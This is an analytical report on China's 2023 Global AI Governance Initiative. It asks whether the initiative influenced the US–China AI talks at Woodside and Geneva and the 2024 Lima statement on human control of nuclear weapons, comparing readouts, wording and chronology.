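# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the US–China government talks on AI

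## What the initiative of October 2023 says and how its influence can be tested

The Global AI Governance Initiative is China's statement of principles for governing artificial intelligence internationally. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023. Four weeks later, Xi and US President Joe Biden met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once under that agreement, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed on a new AI dialogue. The initiative could have caused the talks, set their agenda or supplied their wording, or it may only have recorded positions that Chinese diplomats would have taken anyway.

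### Announcement, form and circulation

Xi launched the initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of governments that take part in China's programme of infrastructure building and trade abroad. His keynote speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), listed eight steps to support Belt and Road cooperation and gave the initiative only two sentences, under the fifth step, on science and technology. One announced the initiative, and the other offered more "exchanges and dialogue with other countries", without naming any. The same day, a spokesperson set out the initiative's core points in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) and tied them to three of Xi's broader programmes, on development, security and civilization.

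The full English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is less than two pages long, with three opening paragraphs and eleven recommendations. It is not binding. The recommendations follow the words "we would like to suggest" and usually use the verb "should". The text has no provision for signature, sets no deadlines and creates no body to check compliance.

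The initiative reached the United Nations within a week. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wrote to the Secretary-General asking him to circulate the text (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*), and on 30 October the UN distributed it as General Assembly document A/78/565. This put the text in front of every member state but involved no vote or endorsement. It also gave Chinese diplomats an official reference to cite, which they still use. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), written for a UN panel on science and technology, reproduced the initiative.

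### The clauses that bear on Washington

The fourth recommendation is the most political. In it, China claims that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The words "social system" extend this claim to one-party states as well as democracies. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. The text does not name any country, but the United States and its allies are the obvious targets.

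In the eleventh recommendation, China asks for a greater voice for developing countries and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on creating an international institution to govern AI. Every country has a seat at the UN, but China is not a member of the G7, a group of rich democracies that was then drafting its own AI principles.

Other clauses would have caused little offence in Washington. In the fifth recommendation, China proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", meaning closer scrutiny for riskier systems, and asks "R&D entities" (the organisations that build AI) to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This request to developers concerns trustworthy technology in general. China addresses military AI separately, in a single sentence of the third recommendation, urging all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a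 prudent and responsible attitude" to it.

The initiative does not mention nuclear weapons or the United States, and it does not propose bilateral talks. China already had language on nuclear risk that it could have used. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which the Chinese government published eight months earlier, endorsed the formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Proposal of the People’s Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (2023), a long statement on global governance that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in September 2023, also addressed nuclear risk. Both documents discuss AI as well, but neither connects the two subjects.

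### The chip rules of 17 October

The day before Xi spoke, the US government tightened its export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The original controls, of 7 October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had responded with less sophisticated variants for Chinese customers. The new rules dropped the data-exchange threshold, so a chip could be restricted for its performance alone, and added a limit on "performance density" to prevent further workarounds. They also required a licence for sales of controlled chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and added 13 Chinese entities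 to a trade blacklist.

The initiative opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which looks like a direct answer to the US chip restrictions announced the previous day. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, encouraged this reading by mentioning the initiative and the restrictions together. China also protested the new rules on the day of Xi's speech, as Fortune's *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023) reported.

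The clause answers a long-standing US policy, and Chinese officials would have had reason to write it whether or not new chip export rules came out that week. *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) dates China's difficulty in buying high-end chips to 2015, when the United States barred Intel and others from supplying Chinese supercomputing laboratories. The Biden administration had also told Beijing that an update to the rules would come that month, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*, which quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complaining, before the update appeared, that Washington was destabilizing "global industrial and supply chains".

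### Whom the initiative addressed

Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, argued in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that China was using the initiative both to court developing countries as a champion of equal access and to fight back against American limits on its chip industry. Huang also noted that China set out its position just before two Western-led meetings. Britain was to host its AI Safety Summit two weeks later, and the G7 was about to resume its own AI process.

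Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that China's appeal to developing countries predates the initiative. They say China has been vocal since around 2019 about equal benefits from AI and equal participation in governing it, and that many Chinese experts found the West an unwilling partner and advised their government to look to the Global South. China had an opening there. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few states take a continuous part in the most significant international work on AI rules. The appeal has had limited success. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, finds that developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars but have not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push.

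Xi presented the initiative to Belt and Road partners, and its complaints about exclusive groups work better as an argument to third countries than as an opening offer to Washington. Even before looking at the talks themselves, this makes it less likely that China designed the text as a basis for negotiating with the United States, though Chinese negotiators could still have used it as one later.

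### Phrases older than the initiative

Much of the initiative's wording had appeared in earlier Chinese statements. In Geneva in December 2021, China submitted a paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, 2021). It presented a companion paper on ethics there in November 2022 (Chinese government, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*, 2022). In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" (Zhang, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023). In August, Xi spoke on AI to the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies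 that includes Brazil, Russia and India ("The World and Japan" Database, 2023).

| Subject | Wording in the initiative | Earlier Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | "prudent and responsible attitude" | "prudent and responsible manner" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) |
| Human control | "always remains under human control" | "always under the control of humans" (Chinese government, 2022) |
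| Rival blocs | "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" | "drawing ideological lines" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021); "exclusive groups" (Chinese government, 2022) |
| Regulation by risk | "tiered and category-based management" | "tiered and categorized management" (Chinese government, 2022) |
| International body | "an international institution to govern AI" | "an international mechanism with broad participation" (Chinese government, February 2023) |
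| Aim of governance | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" | The same words ("The World and Japan" Database, August 2023) |

The 2021 paper covers military matters more fully than the initiative does. In it, China asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", warned of miscalculation and damage to "global strategic balance and stability", and wanted weapon systems that humans could suspend at any time. Only one sentence of this remains in the initiative. If Chinese negotiators came to a meeting with a prepared position on military AI, they more likely took it from the 2021 paper.

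A phrase that predates the initiative cannot by itself prove the initiative's influence. If an American official had accepted the words "human control" in 2024, the reason could have been the 2022 ethics paper, the 2021 military paper, or views that Americans already held. Three parts of the initiative have no close match in the two position papers: the claim of equal rights whatever a country's social system, the call to make AI available on open-source terms, and the objection to disrupting the AI supply chain. The military paper does mention the right of all countries to technological progress, but in much more general terms. If any of these three parts appeared in a US–China document, it would be good evidence of the initiative's influence. However, two of them are aimed at American policy, so they are the ones Washington would be least willing to sign.

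Translation also makes the comparison harder. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Huang notes that the English version of the initiative has "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety". Two English texts may therefore differ where the Chinese is identical, or match partly because of the translator's word choices.

### Why timing proves little, and four tests

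Both governments were reacting to the same events, so the initiative and the Woodside agreement could have come within four weeks of each other even if neither influenced the other. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI had become a higher priority for governments everywhere. When the Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, Guterres said he was "shocked and impressed" by generative AI (Guterres 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). China and the United States both spoke at the debate, and the United States warned against using AI to censor and repress people, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. Relations between the two countries were also improving, which tends to produce agreements to talk on many subjects. Reuters counted several visits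 and meetings by senior American officials in the months before October.

China was also issuing statements on AI so often that almost any date would have fallen soon after one. If Xi had never announced the initiative, the Woodside agreement would still have come nine weeks after the September proposal on global governance, and an observer could have drawn the same inference from that proposal.

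Better evidence has to come from the content and history of each step. Asking four questions about every exchange between the two governments can provide it.

1. Who proposed the step, and when? If American officials raised it first, or if either side raised it before 18 October 2023, the initiative did not cause it. A later Chinese proposal keeps the possibility open but does not establish it, because China could have made the same proposal on the strength of its older papers. Private discussions complicate the dating, since the first public mention of an idea may come long after a diplomat first suggested it.

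2. Does the agreed wording match the initiative and nothing earlier? The match has to be specific. Natorski shows how much vocabulary international AI documents share: declarations from the UN and from Britain's AI Safety Summit alike pair great opportunities with serious risks, and so does the first paragraph of the initiative. Common phrases of this sort carry almost no information about who borrowed from whom.

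3. Do the readouts or the negotiators cite it? A readout is a government's own published summary of a diplomatic meeting. Each side issues its own, and the two often differ, so a reference in the Chinese readout alone shows only what Beijing wanted on the record. Such references were also a matter of routine. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported that in November 2023 Gao Lin, an official of China's internet regulator, proposed promoting the initiative "across various platforms and occasions". A citation in an American readout or a joint document would count for far more, as would an American negotiator's account of having discussed the text.

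4. Did Washington accept anything it had not already wanted? This requires knowing the American position beforehand. Agreement that AI carries risks, or that developers should test their systems, would be no concession, since the United States was already making similar proposals. A relaxation of the chip rules would be one, and so would American support for a UN institution to govern AI. Even then the initiative would need a link to the change, because Washington might have given way for reasons of trade or in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

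## From the Woodside summit to the Geneva meeting, November 2023 to May 2024

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in San Francisco. They agreed to reopen military channels that China had shut in 2022 and to set up a working group on illegal drugs. They also agreed to talk about AI, a smaller item that the two governments described differently.

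### The Woodside readouts

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has a single sentence on AI, which gives the purpose of the talks as "to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety".

The Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentions AI four times, always as a field for cooperation. It lists AI with climate change as a common interest and with counternarcotics as an area for joint work. It describes the agreement only as "China-U.S. government talks on AI", without stating a subject for the talks, and never connects AI with risk or safety. In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), published the next day, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the Chinese statement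 vaguer than the American one and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear.

Neither government named the initiative. The closest either came was Xi's remark that the two countries should "keep their initiatives open to each other", which belongs to a passage on international and regional problems and does not mention AI. Xi also protested against US export controls, investment screening and sanctions, while Biden said he would continue to prevent advanced American technology from being used against US security. The same dispute later took over the Geneva meeting.

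### Who proposed the talks

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met in Malta in September 2023, a month before Xi announced the initiative, and discussed creating an AI dialogue. According to *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China* (Sevastopulo, 2024), a Financial Times account based on interviews with officials of both governments, they were working out what a Biden–Xi summit could achieve. The possibilities included AI, the military channels and a deal on fentanyl. Wang visited Washington in October, met Biden, and settled the last details of the summit with Sullivan.

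Sevastopulo does not say who raised AI in Malta, or whether it came up during Wang's October visit. A Chinese official gave him one indirect clue, saying that Wang pressed three themes in his meetings with Sullivan, none of them an AI dialogue: Taiwan, China's objection to calling the relationship a competition, and its opposition to export controls.

Sullivan's later recollections also suggest that the proposal was American. In an interview for a Los Angeles Times article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he said that Xi and Wang believed in the need for cooperation and "authorized it", but with much less urgency than the Americans. He added that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American diplomatic initiative involving restrictions. His account seems to describe Chinese leaders agreeing to someone else's idea, but he was describing his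 own diplomacy and did not say outright that Washington had made the proposal. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund had told Breaking Defense that Beijing itself had signalled a wish to join discussions on AI rules.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, has also received some of the credit. Wang Jisi, a Chinese scholar of international relations, wrote in a tribute republished by Peking University that the Woodside outcome should be counted partly as the work of Kissinger and Graham Allison of Harvard. On 11 October 2023, Kissinger told Wang that the US and Chinese governments and private institutions should hold a dialogue on AI. Two days later, he and Allison published an article urging the two countries to work together on AI arms control. The article came too late to have inspired the Malta discussion. Kissinger could have raised the idea when he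 met Xi in Beijing on 20 July, but Wang's account of that visit describes Xi's warm reception and does not mention AI.

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November, is another possible explanation. The United States and China both attended and signed its declaration, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The summit also came after Malta, so it cannot explain the original idea. It could have made agreement easier, since China had just signed a text on AI risk alongside the United States. The White House's sentence about risk and safety is also closer to Bletchley's subject than to the initiative's complaints about blocs and supply chains. But two weeks after Bletchley, the Chinese ministry left risk and safety out of its own account of the Woodside agreement.

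Different Chinese agencies also handled the two efforts. Sheehan reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was the lead author of the initiative, while the Ministry of Science and Technology led the delegation to Bletchley. He warned American officials that the Chinese leadership had sent mixed messages about which agency would take charge abroad. A diplomat, rather than an official from either agency, led the Chinese side in Geneva.

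### What Washington expected

The meeting took six months to arrange. After meeting Wang in Bangkok in late January 2024, Sullivan said that the dialogue could start in the spring (Magnier, *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*). US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April to hold the first round (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

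On a call with reporters the Friday before the Geneva meeting, American officials said the talks would be limited to "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They expected no "deliverables", or concrete results. They ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which excluded export controls from the talks. But they thought it "worth opening a channel".

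The officials planned to complain about the Chinese military's growing use of AI and hoped to lay the groundwork for later rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). They would not say whether the two sides might make a pledge about AI and nuclear weapons. According to Martina and Hunnicutt, one official told reporters that the two countries were competing to shape the rules on AI but might find some that could be "embraced by all countries".

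In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, an essay translated by CSIS, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that China and the United States would make more progress on the social problems that AI creates, and on its use against crime and terrorism, than on defence.

### The meeting of 14 May and its two readouts

Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). They issued no joint statement. The American readout is the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese government's website carries an English version of the Chinese readout, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) published the Chinese original with a separate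 translation.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao (head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania) |
| Agencies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign ministry; science ministry; industry ministry; National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner); Cyberspace Administration; the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
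| Subject of the talks | "AI safety and risk management" | "risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern" |
| Aim for AI | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, with benefits for developing and developed countries | "putting people first"; technology that is "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| International rules | "global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI | The UN as "the main channel" |
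| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |
| What comes next | "open lines of communication" | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that Adrienne Watson, the council's spokesperson, did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. The Chinese complaint is plainer and refers above all to the chip controls. Geopolitechs translates the Chinese phrase as "restrictions and pressure", while the official English version has "restrictions and repression".

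Several points made by Chinese officials resemble the initiative. They again wanted a leading role for the UN, and they protested against American restrictions, the same grievance as in the initiative's clause on supply chains. The closest match in wording is their call for a global framework and standards for AI governance that enjoy broad consensus, which is almost the same as a phrase in the initiative's opening paragraphs. But Xi had already used that phrase when he spoke to the BRICS countries in August 2023, and Chinese officials presented "putting people first" as something China has always believed, without citing a document.

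China's readout of the Geneva meeting does not name the Global AI Governance Initiative, though a translation can suggest that it does. *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*, by Zhuang, Han and Sim, reports that both sides presented their "governance initiatives". The Chinese word is *jucuo*, meaning measures, whereas the initiative's title uses *changyi*.

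Watson's statement contains nothing on the UN or on easing restrictions. It does mention sustainable development and developing countries. According to China-US Focus, American officials were promoting AI for development to compete with Beijing for the support of the Global South, which is a more likely explanation for the wording than a gesture toward Chinese themes. The officials put most of their effort into the G7. Keaten and Chan observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

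### Explanations for the thin result

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan said loss of control seemed abstract to Chinese leaders because they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match the full range of human abilities. China-US Focus reports that Chinese officials also proposed joint research projects and looser limits on technology. American officials had publicly ruled out both four days earlier.

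The newspaper also reports that the Americans arrived with high hopes, which seems to conflict with what their colleagues had told the press. Officials may have lowered expectations in public while privately wanting more, or disappointment may have changed how the attendees remember their hopes. The article does not identify the four attendees or include a Chinese participant's account of the meeting.

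Other analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, similarly complained that China had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's summary of his remarks. But the readouts show that China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part, and that a White House official and a diplomat led the American team. The criticism is accurate about who led the Chinese side, and it may also be accurate about the other delegates, whom neither government named.

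*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also says the delegations were mismatched, and adds that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The second claim is doubtful, because neither readout mentions military AI and neither country listed its defence ministry among the participants, although American officials had said they would raise the subject.

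Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blamed the failure on poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda, which they had had eight months since Malta to settle. The Woodside readouts had already differed, one emphasising risk and the other cooperation, and the Geneva readouts suggest that nobody had reconciled the two. Hass's explanation seems better than one based on the delegates' job titles. More engineers on the Chinese side might have improved the discussion of risk, but they could not have negotiated over chips with Americans who had no authority to do so.

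American officials responded that they had wanted a channel and now had one. Nathaniel Fick, then US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the channel would let the two countries find areas to work together while competing in others, according to China-US Focus. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that both governments had set low expectations and that the meeting mattered as a precedent. He also warned that export controls would remain a source of tension in any later round. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that Geneva brought no significant results, but calls the meeting itself an important step and says the two sides identified areas of risk for further work. However, the channel was used for only one meeting, which limited its usefulness.

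### Why no second meeting took place

Both governments said in the summer of 2024 that they wanted another round of talks. Sullivan and Wang met near Beijing on 27–28 August and, according to the Chinese readout, agreed to arrange a second session (translated by Geopolitechs in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024). China Daily, a state newspaper, gave the timing as "at an appropriate time". The White House readout (2024) mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. At a press conference the following day, Sullivan spoke of "work towards another round" (White House, 2024).

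A second round of talks never took place. A newsletter on AI safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI after May 2024. Neither government appears to have given a reason. An outright Chinese refusal is unlikely, since Beijing's August readout was firmer than Washington's about meeting again.

The US election calendar partly explains why there was no second meeting. By late August, the presidential election was ten weeks away, and Biden had already left the race. Chinese officials, whom Sullivan described as seeing AI diplomacy as a long-term process, had little reason to hurry into technical talks with a departing administration. AI diplomacy did not stop altogether, since the two sides reached an agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team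 to take up the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. The dispute over the agenda also remained unresolved, but nothing in the public record shows that it prevented a second meeting.

### The four tests

The timing largely rules out the initiative as the cause of the decision to talk. Sullivan and Wang were already discussing an AI dialogue in September 2023, so the initiative, announced in October, did not prompt the idea, whichever of them raised it. Chinese officials may have been drafting the initiative by then, and a general Chinese interest in AI diplomacy could lie behind both, but that would not mean that one caused the other. The remaining tests provide no further evidence that the initiative influenced the decision. The Woodside readouts do not cite it or share any distinctive wording with it, and Washington made no concession by agreeing to talks that, by Sullivan's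 account, it wanted more than Beijing did.

The initiative's influence on the content of the Geneva talks is harder to judge, because Chinese officials made arguments there that also appear in the initiative. Those arguments had older sources, however. Wang pressed Sullivan about export controls in Vienna in May 2023, five months before the initiative, and the phrase about broad consensus goes back at least to Xi's BRICS speech. The Chinese readout omits the initiative's name and two of its more original claims, on equal rights and on open-source AI, even though Chinese officials had full control of the text.

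Washington accepted none of the Chinese points. The evidence suggests at most that the initiative gave Yang Tao's delegation a convenient summary of positions it would have brought to Geneva anyway.

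## The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the US presidential election. Their officials had never held a second round of the Geneva talks, but the presidents agreed on a few points about AI. The White House readout (2024) covers these points in three sentences. The first credits the AI dialogue and cooperation at the UN, then lists general aims. In the second, the Lima statement, the presidents affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The third concerns military AI in general.

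### The American and Chinese texts

The agreement appears only in the two governments' separate accounts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two in English on the morning of 17 November. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is a formal readout, and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published about three and a half hours later, is a spokesperson's commentary.

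| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | "candid and constructive dialogue"; co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions | The same | The same |
| General aims | Address AI risks; improve safety and cooperation; "AI for good for all" | Cooperation; "AI for good for all" | Deal with AI risks; make AI safer; cooperation; "AI for good and for all" |
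| Nuclear weapons | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words | The same words |
| Military AI | "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "prudent and responsible attitude" |

The formal Chinese readout does not mention risk or safety, and neither did the ministry's account of the Woodside meeting. The overview published the same morning mentions both, so the omission probably reflects what Beijing wanted to emphasise rather than a disagreement. The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua calls the earlier talks a dialogue on "AI governance", a broader subject than the risks American officials had wanted to discuss.

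Both governments treated the sentence on nuclear weapons as a statement about AI, although it does not mention AI. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", according to the White House transcript. Beijing's English-language news brief, published by Xinhua as *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added the words "instead of AI". None of the American or Chinese accounts mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative.

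### The two UN resolutions

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States led the text, which had 123 co-sponsors, including China, and passed without a vote. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an article in an international law journal, traces the resolution's central phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, to an executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. In the resolution, the Assembly asks governments to protect human rights, manage risks and help developing countries gain access to AI. The resolution creates no rules or institutions and covers only civilian uses.

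The UN General Assembly then adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July, also by consensus. It focuses on helping developing countries acquire AI skills, infrastructure and a say in AI rules. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and China Daily described the United States as a "last-minute addition". China's UN mission claimed that the text "fully reflects the core essence" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024), but a comparison of the two texts supports only part of that claim.

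| The initiative, October 2023 | The resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assistance to developing countries to close the gap in AI | The main purpose, including training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| "Equal rights" to develop and use AI, whatever a country's social system | "Equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property; nothing on social systems |
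| AI technologies available on open-source terms | Governments should weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI |
| Opposition to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI | A central UN role in "international development cooperation"; no new institution |

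The resolution includes the initiative's development programme but drops or softens its complaints against the United States. It does not name the initiative, though it reaffirms the American resolution and repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". A spokesperson for the US mission said that negotiators had shaped the text to further the approach Washington set out in March.

Washington therefore accepted little that was new. Its own resolution had already called for capacity building, technology transfer and an end to the digital divide. The clause on the business environment came closest to a concession, and China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, immediately used it to criticize a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports his argument that the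 rule did not foster an inclusive business environment. But the resolution is not binding, and the clause is general enough that American diplomats could support it without accepting Fu's reading.

### Western pledges before Lima

The commitment to human control of nuclear weapons has a longer history on the American side. In early 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that leading states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted Washington to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) records that in August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over "all actions critical to informing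 and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated the commitment that October in its review of nuclear policy, a year before Xi announced the initiative.

Press reports before the Woodside summit suggested that a US–China pledge on AI and nuclear weapons was near, but the presidents announced none. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to a report carried by The Edge Malaysia.

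Another opportunity came in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. The summit's outcome document, the "Blueprint for Action", used almost the same wording as the three Western governments, including the words "informing and executing". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. In Lima, a reporter told Sullivan that China had refused to do so and asked whether Beijing had since changed its position. Sullivan did not dispute that China had refused.

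The sentence Xi accepted two months later is narrower, keeping human control over the decision but omitting the actions that inform and execute it. Beijing may have dropped an objection to the principle, or it may have objected only to the broader wording. It may also have preferred a statement negotiated directly with Washington to one drafted at a conference.

### How China came to agree

In Lima, Sullivan would not explain why Beijing had agreed. "I can't speak to their decision-making," he said. Asked whether the Chinese position had changed, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. The Chinese accounts report the agreement without giving a reason for it.

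In January 2026, Sullivan wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Agreeing to the statement would therefore expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also mentions that China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months.

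If the negotiation took more than a year, it had begun by the time of the Woodside summit, and perhaps before Xi announced the initiative. Either way, Washington had been committed to the principle since 2022 and was the side asking for the statement. Neither the initiative nor China's 2021 paper on military AI mentions nuclear weapons, though the paper is a closer precedent because it called for human control over weapon systems.

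Unofficial talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, may also have helped. Sullivan calls these talks valuable and says leading thinkers from both countries have taken part, but he does not credit them with the Lima statement and does not think they can replace talks between governments.

### The Chinese phrase in the military sentence

In the third sentence of its readout, the White House wrote that the presidents stressed the need to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had used the same phrase in a 2021 paper, except that it urged countries to "develop and apply" the technology. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and it suggests that Chinese negotiators supplied the wording.

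The initiative uses the phrase "a prudent and responsible attitude", and the Chinese overview of the Lima meeting also uses "attitude". The American text uses "manner", as the 2021 paper does. The difference matters little, since the two words may be translations of the same Chinese expression.

The initiative may have passed on the phrase "prudent and responsible", but it did not originate it. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN on military AI by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links the two documents. It cites the 2021 paper first, as a set of detailed recommendations, and then the initiative, from which it quotes the phrase. A Chinese negotiator in 2024 could have taken the phrase from either one.

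Washington gave up little by accepting China's familiar phrase, because the United States was already gathering support for its own non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries had backed. The Lima readouts contain nothing like the 2021 paper's objection to "absolute military advantage", which the Pentagon would have found much harder to accept. The wording suggests that the Americans obtained the nuclear sentence in exchange for including the Chinese phrase, but no negotiator has described it that way.

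### What the nuclear sentence covers

The Lima statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. Neither legislature ratified it, and it gives neither government a right to inspect the other's systems. Inspection would be difficult even with such a right. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas outsiders cannot easily count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do.

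Read plainly, the sentence rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons with no human decision, but it does not define "human control". Specialists usually distinguish a human "in the loop", whose authorisation the weapon needs to attack, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The Lima wording fits the first arrangement best. Whether it excludes the second is less clear, because a government could argue that a veto is also a form of control.

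The larger gap concerns everything that happens before the decision. In February 2026 more than sixty specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records eight areas in which they thought militaries could use AI:

- research and development
- monitoring, including early warning of a launch
- advice to leaders
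- war planning and targeting
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
- management of forces
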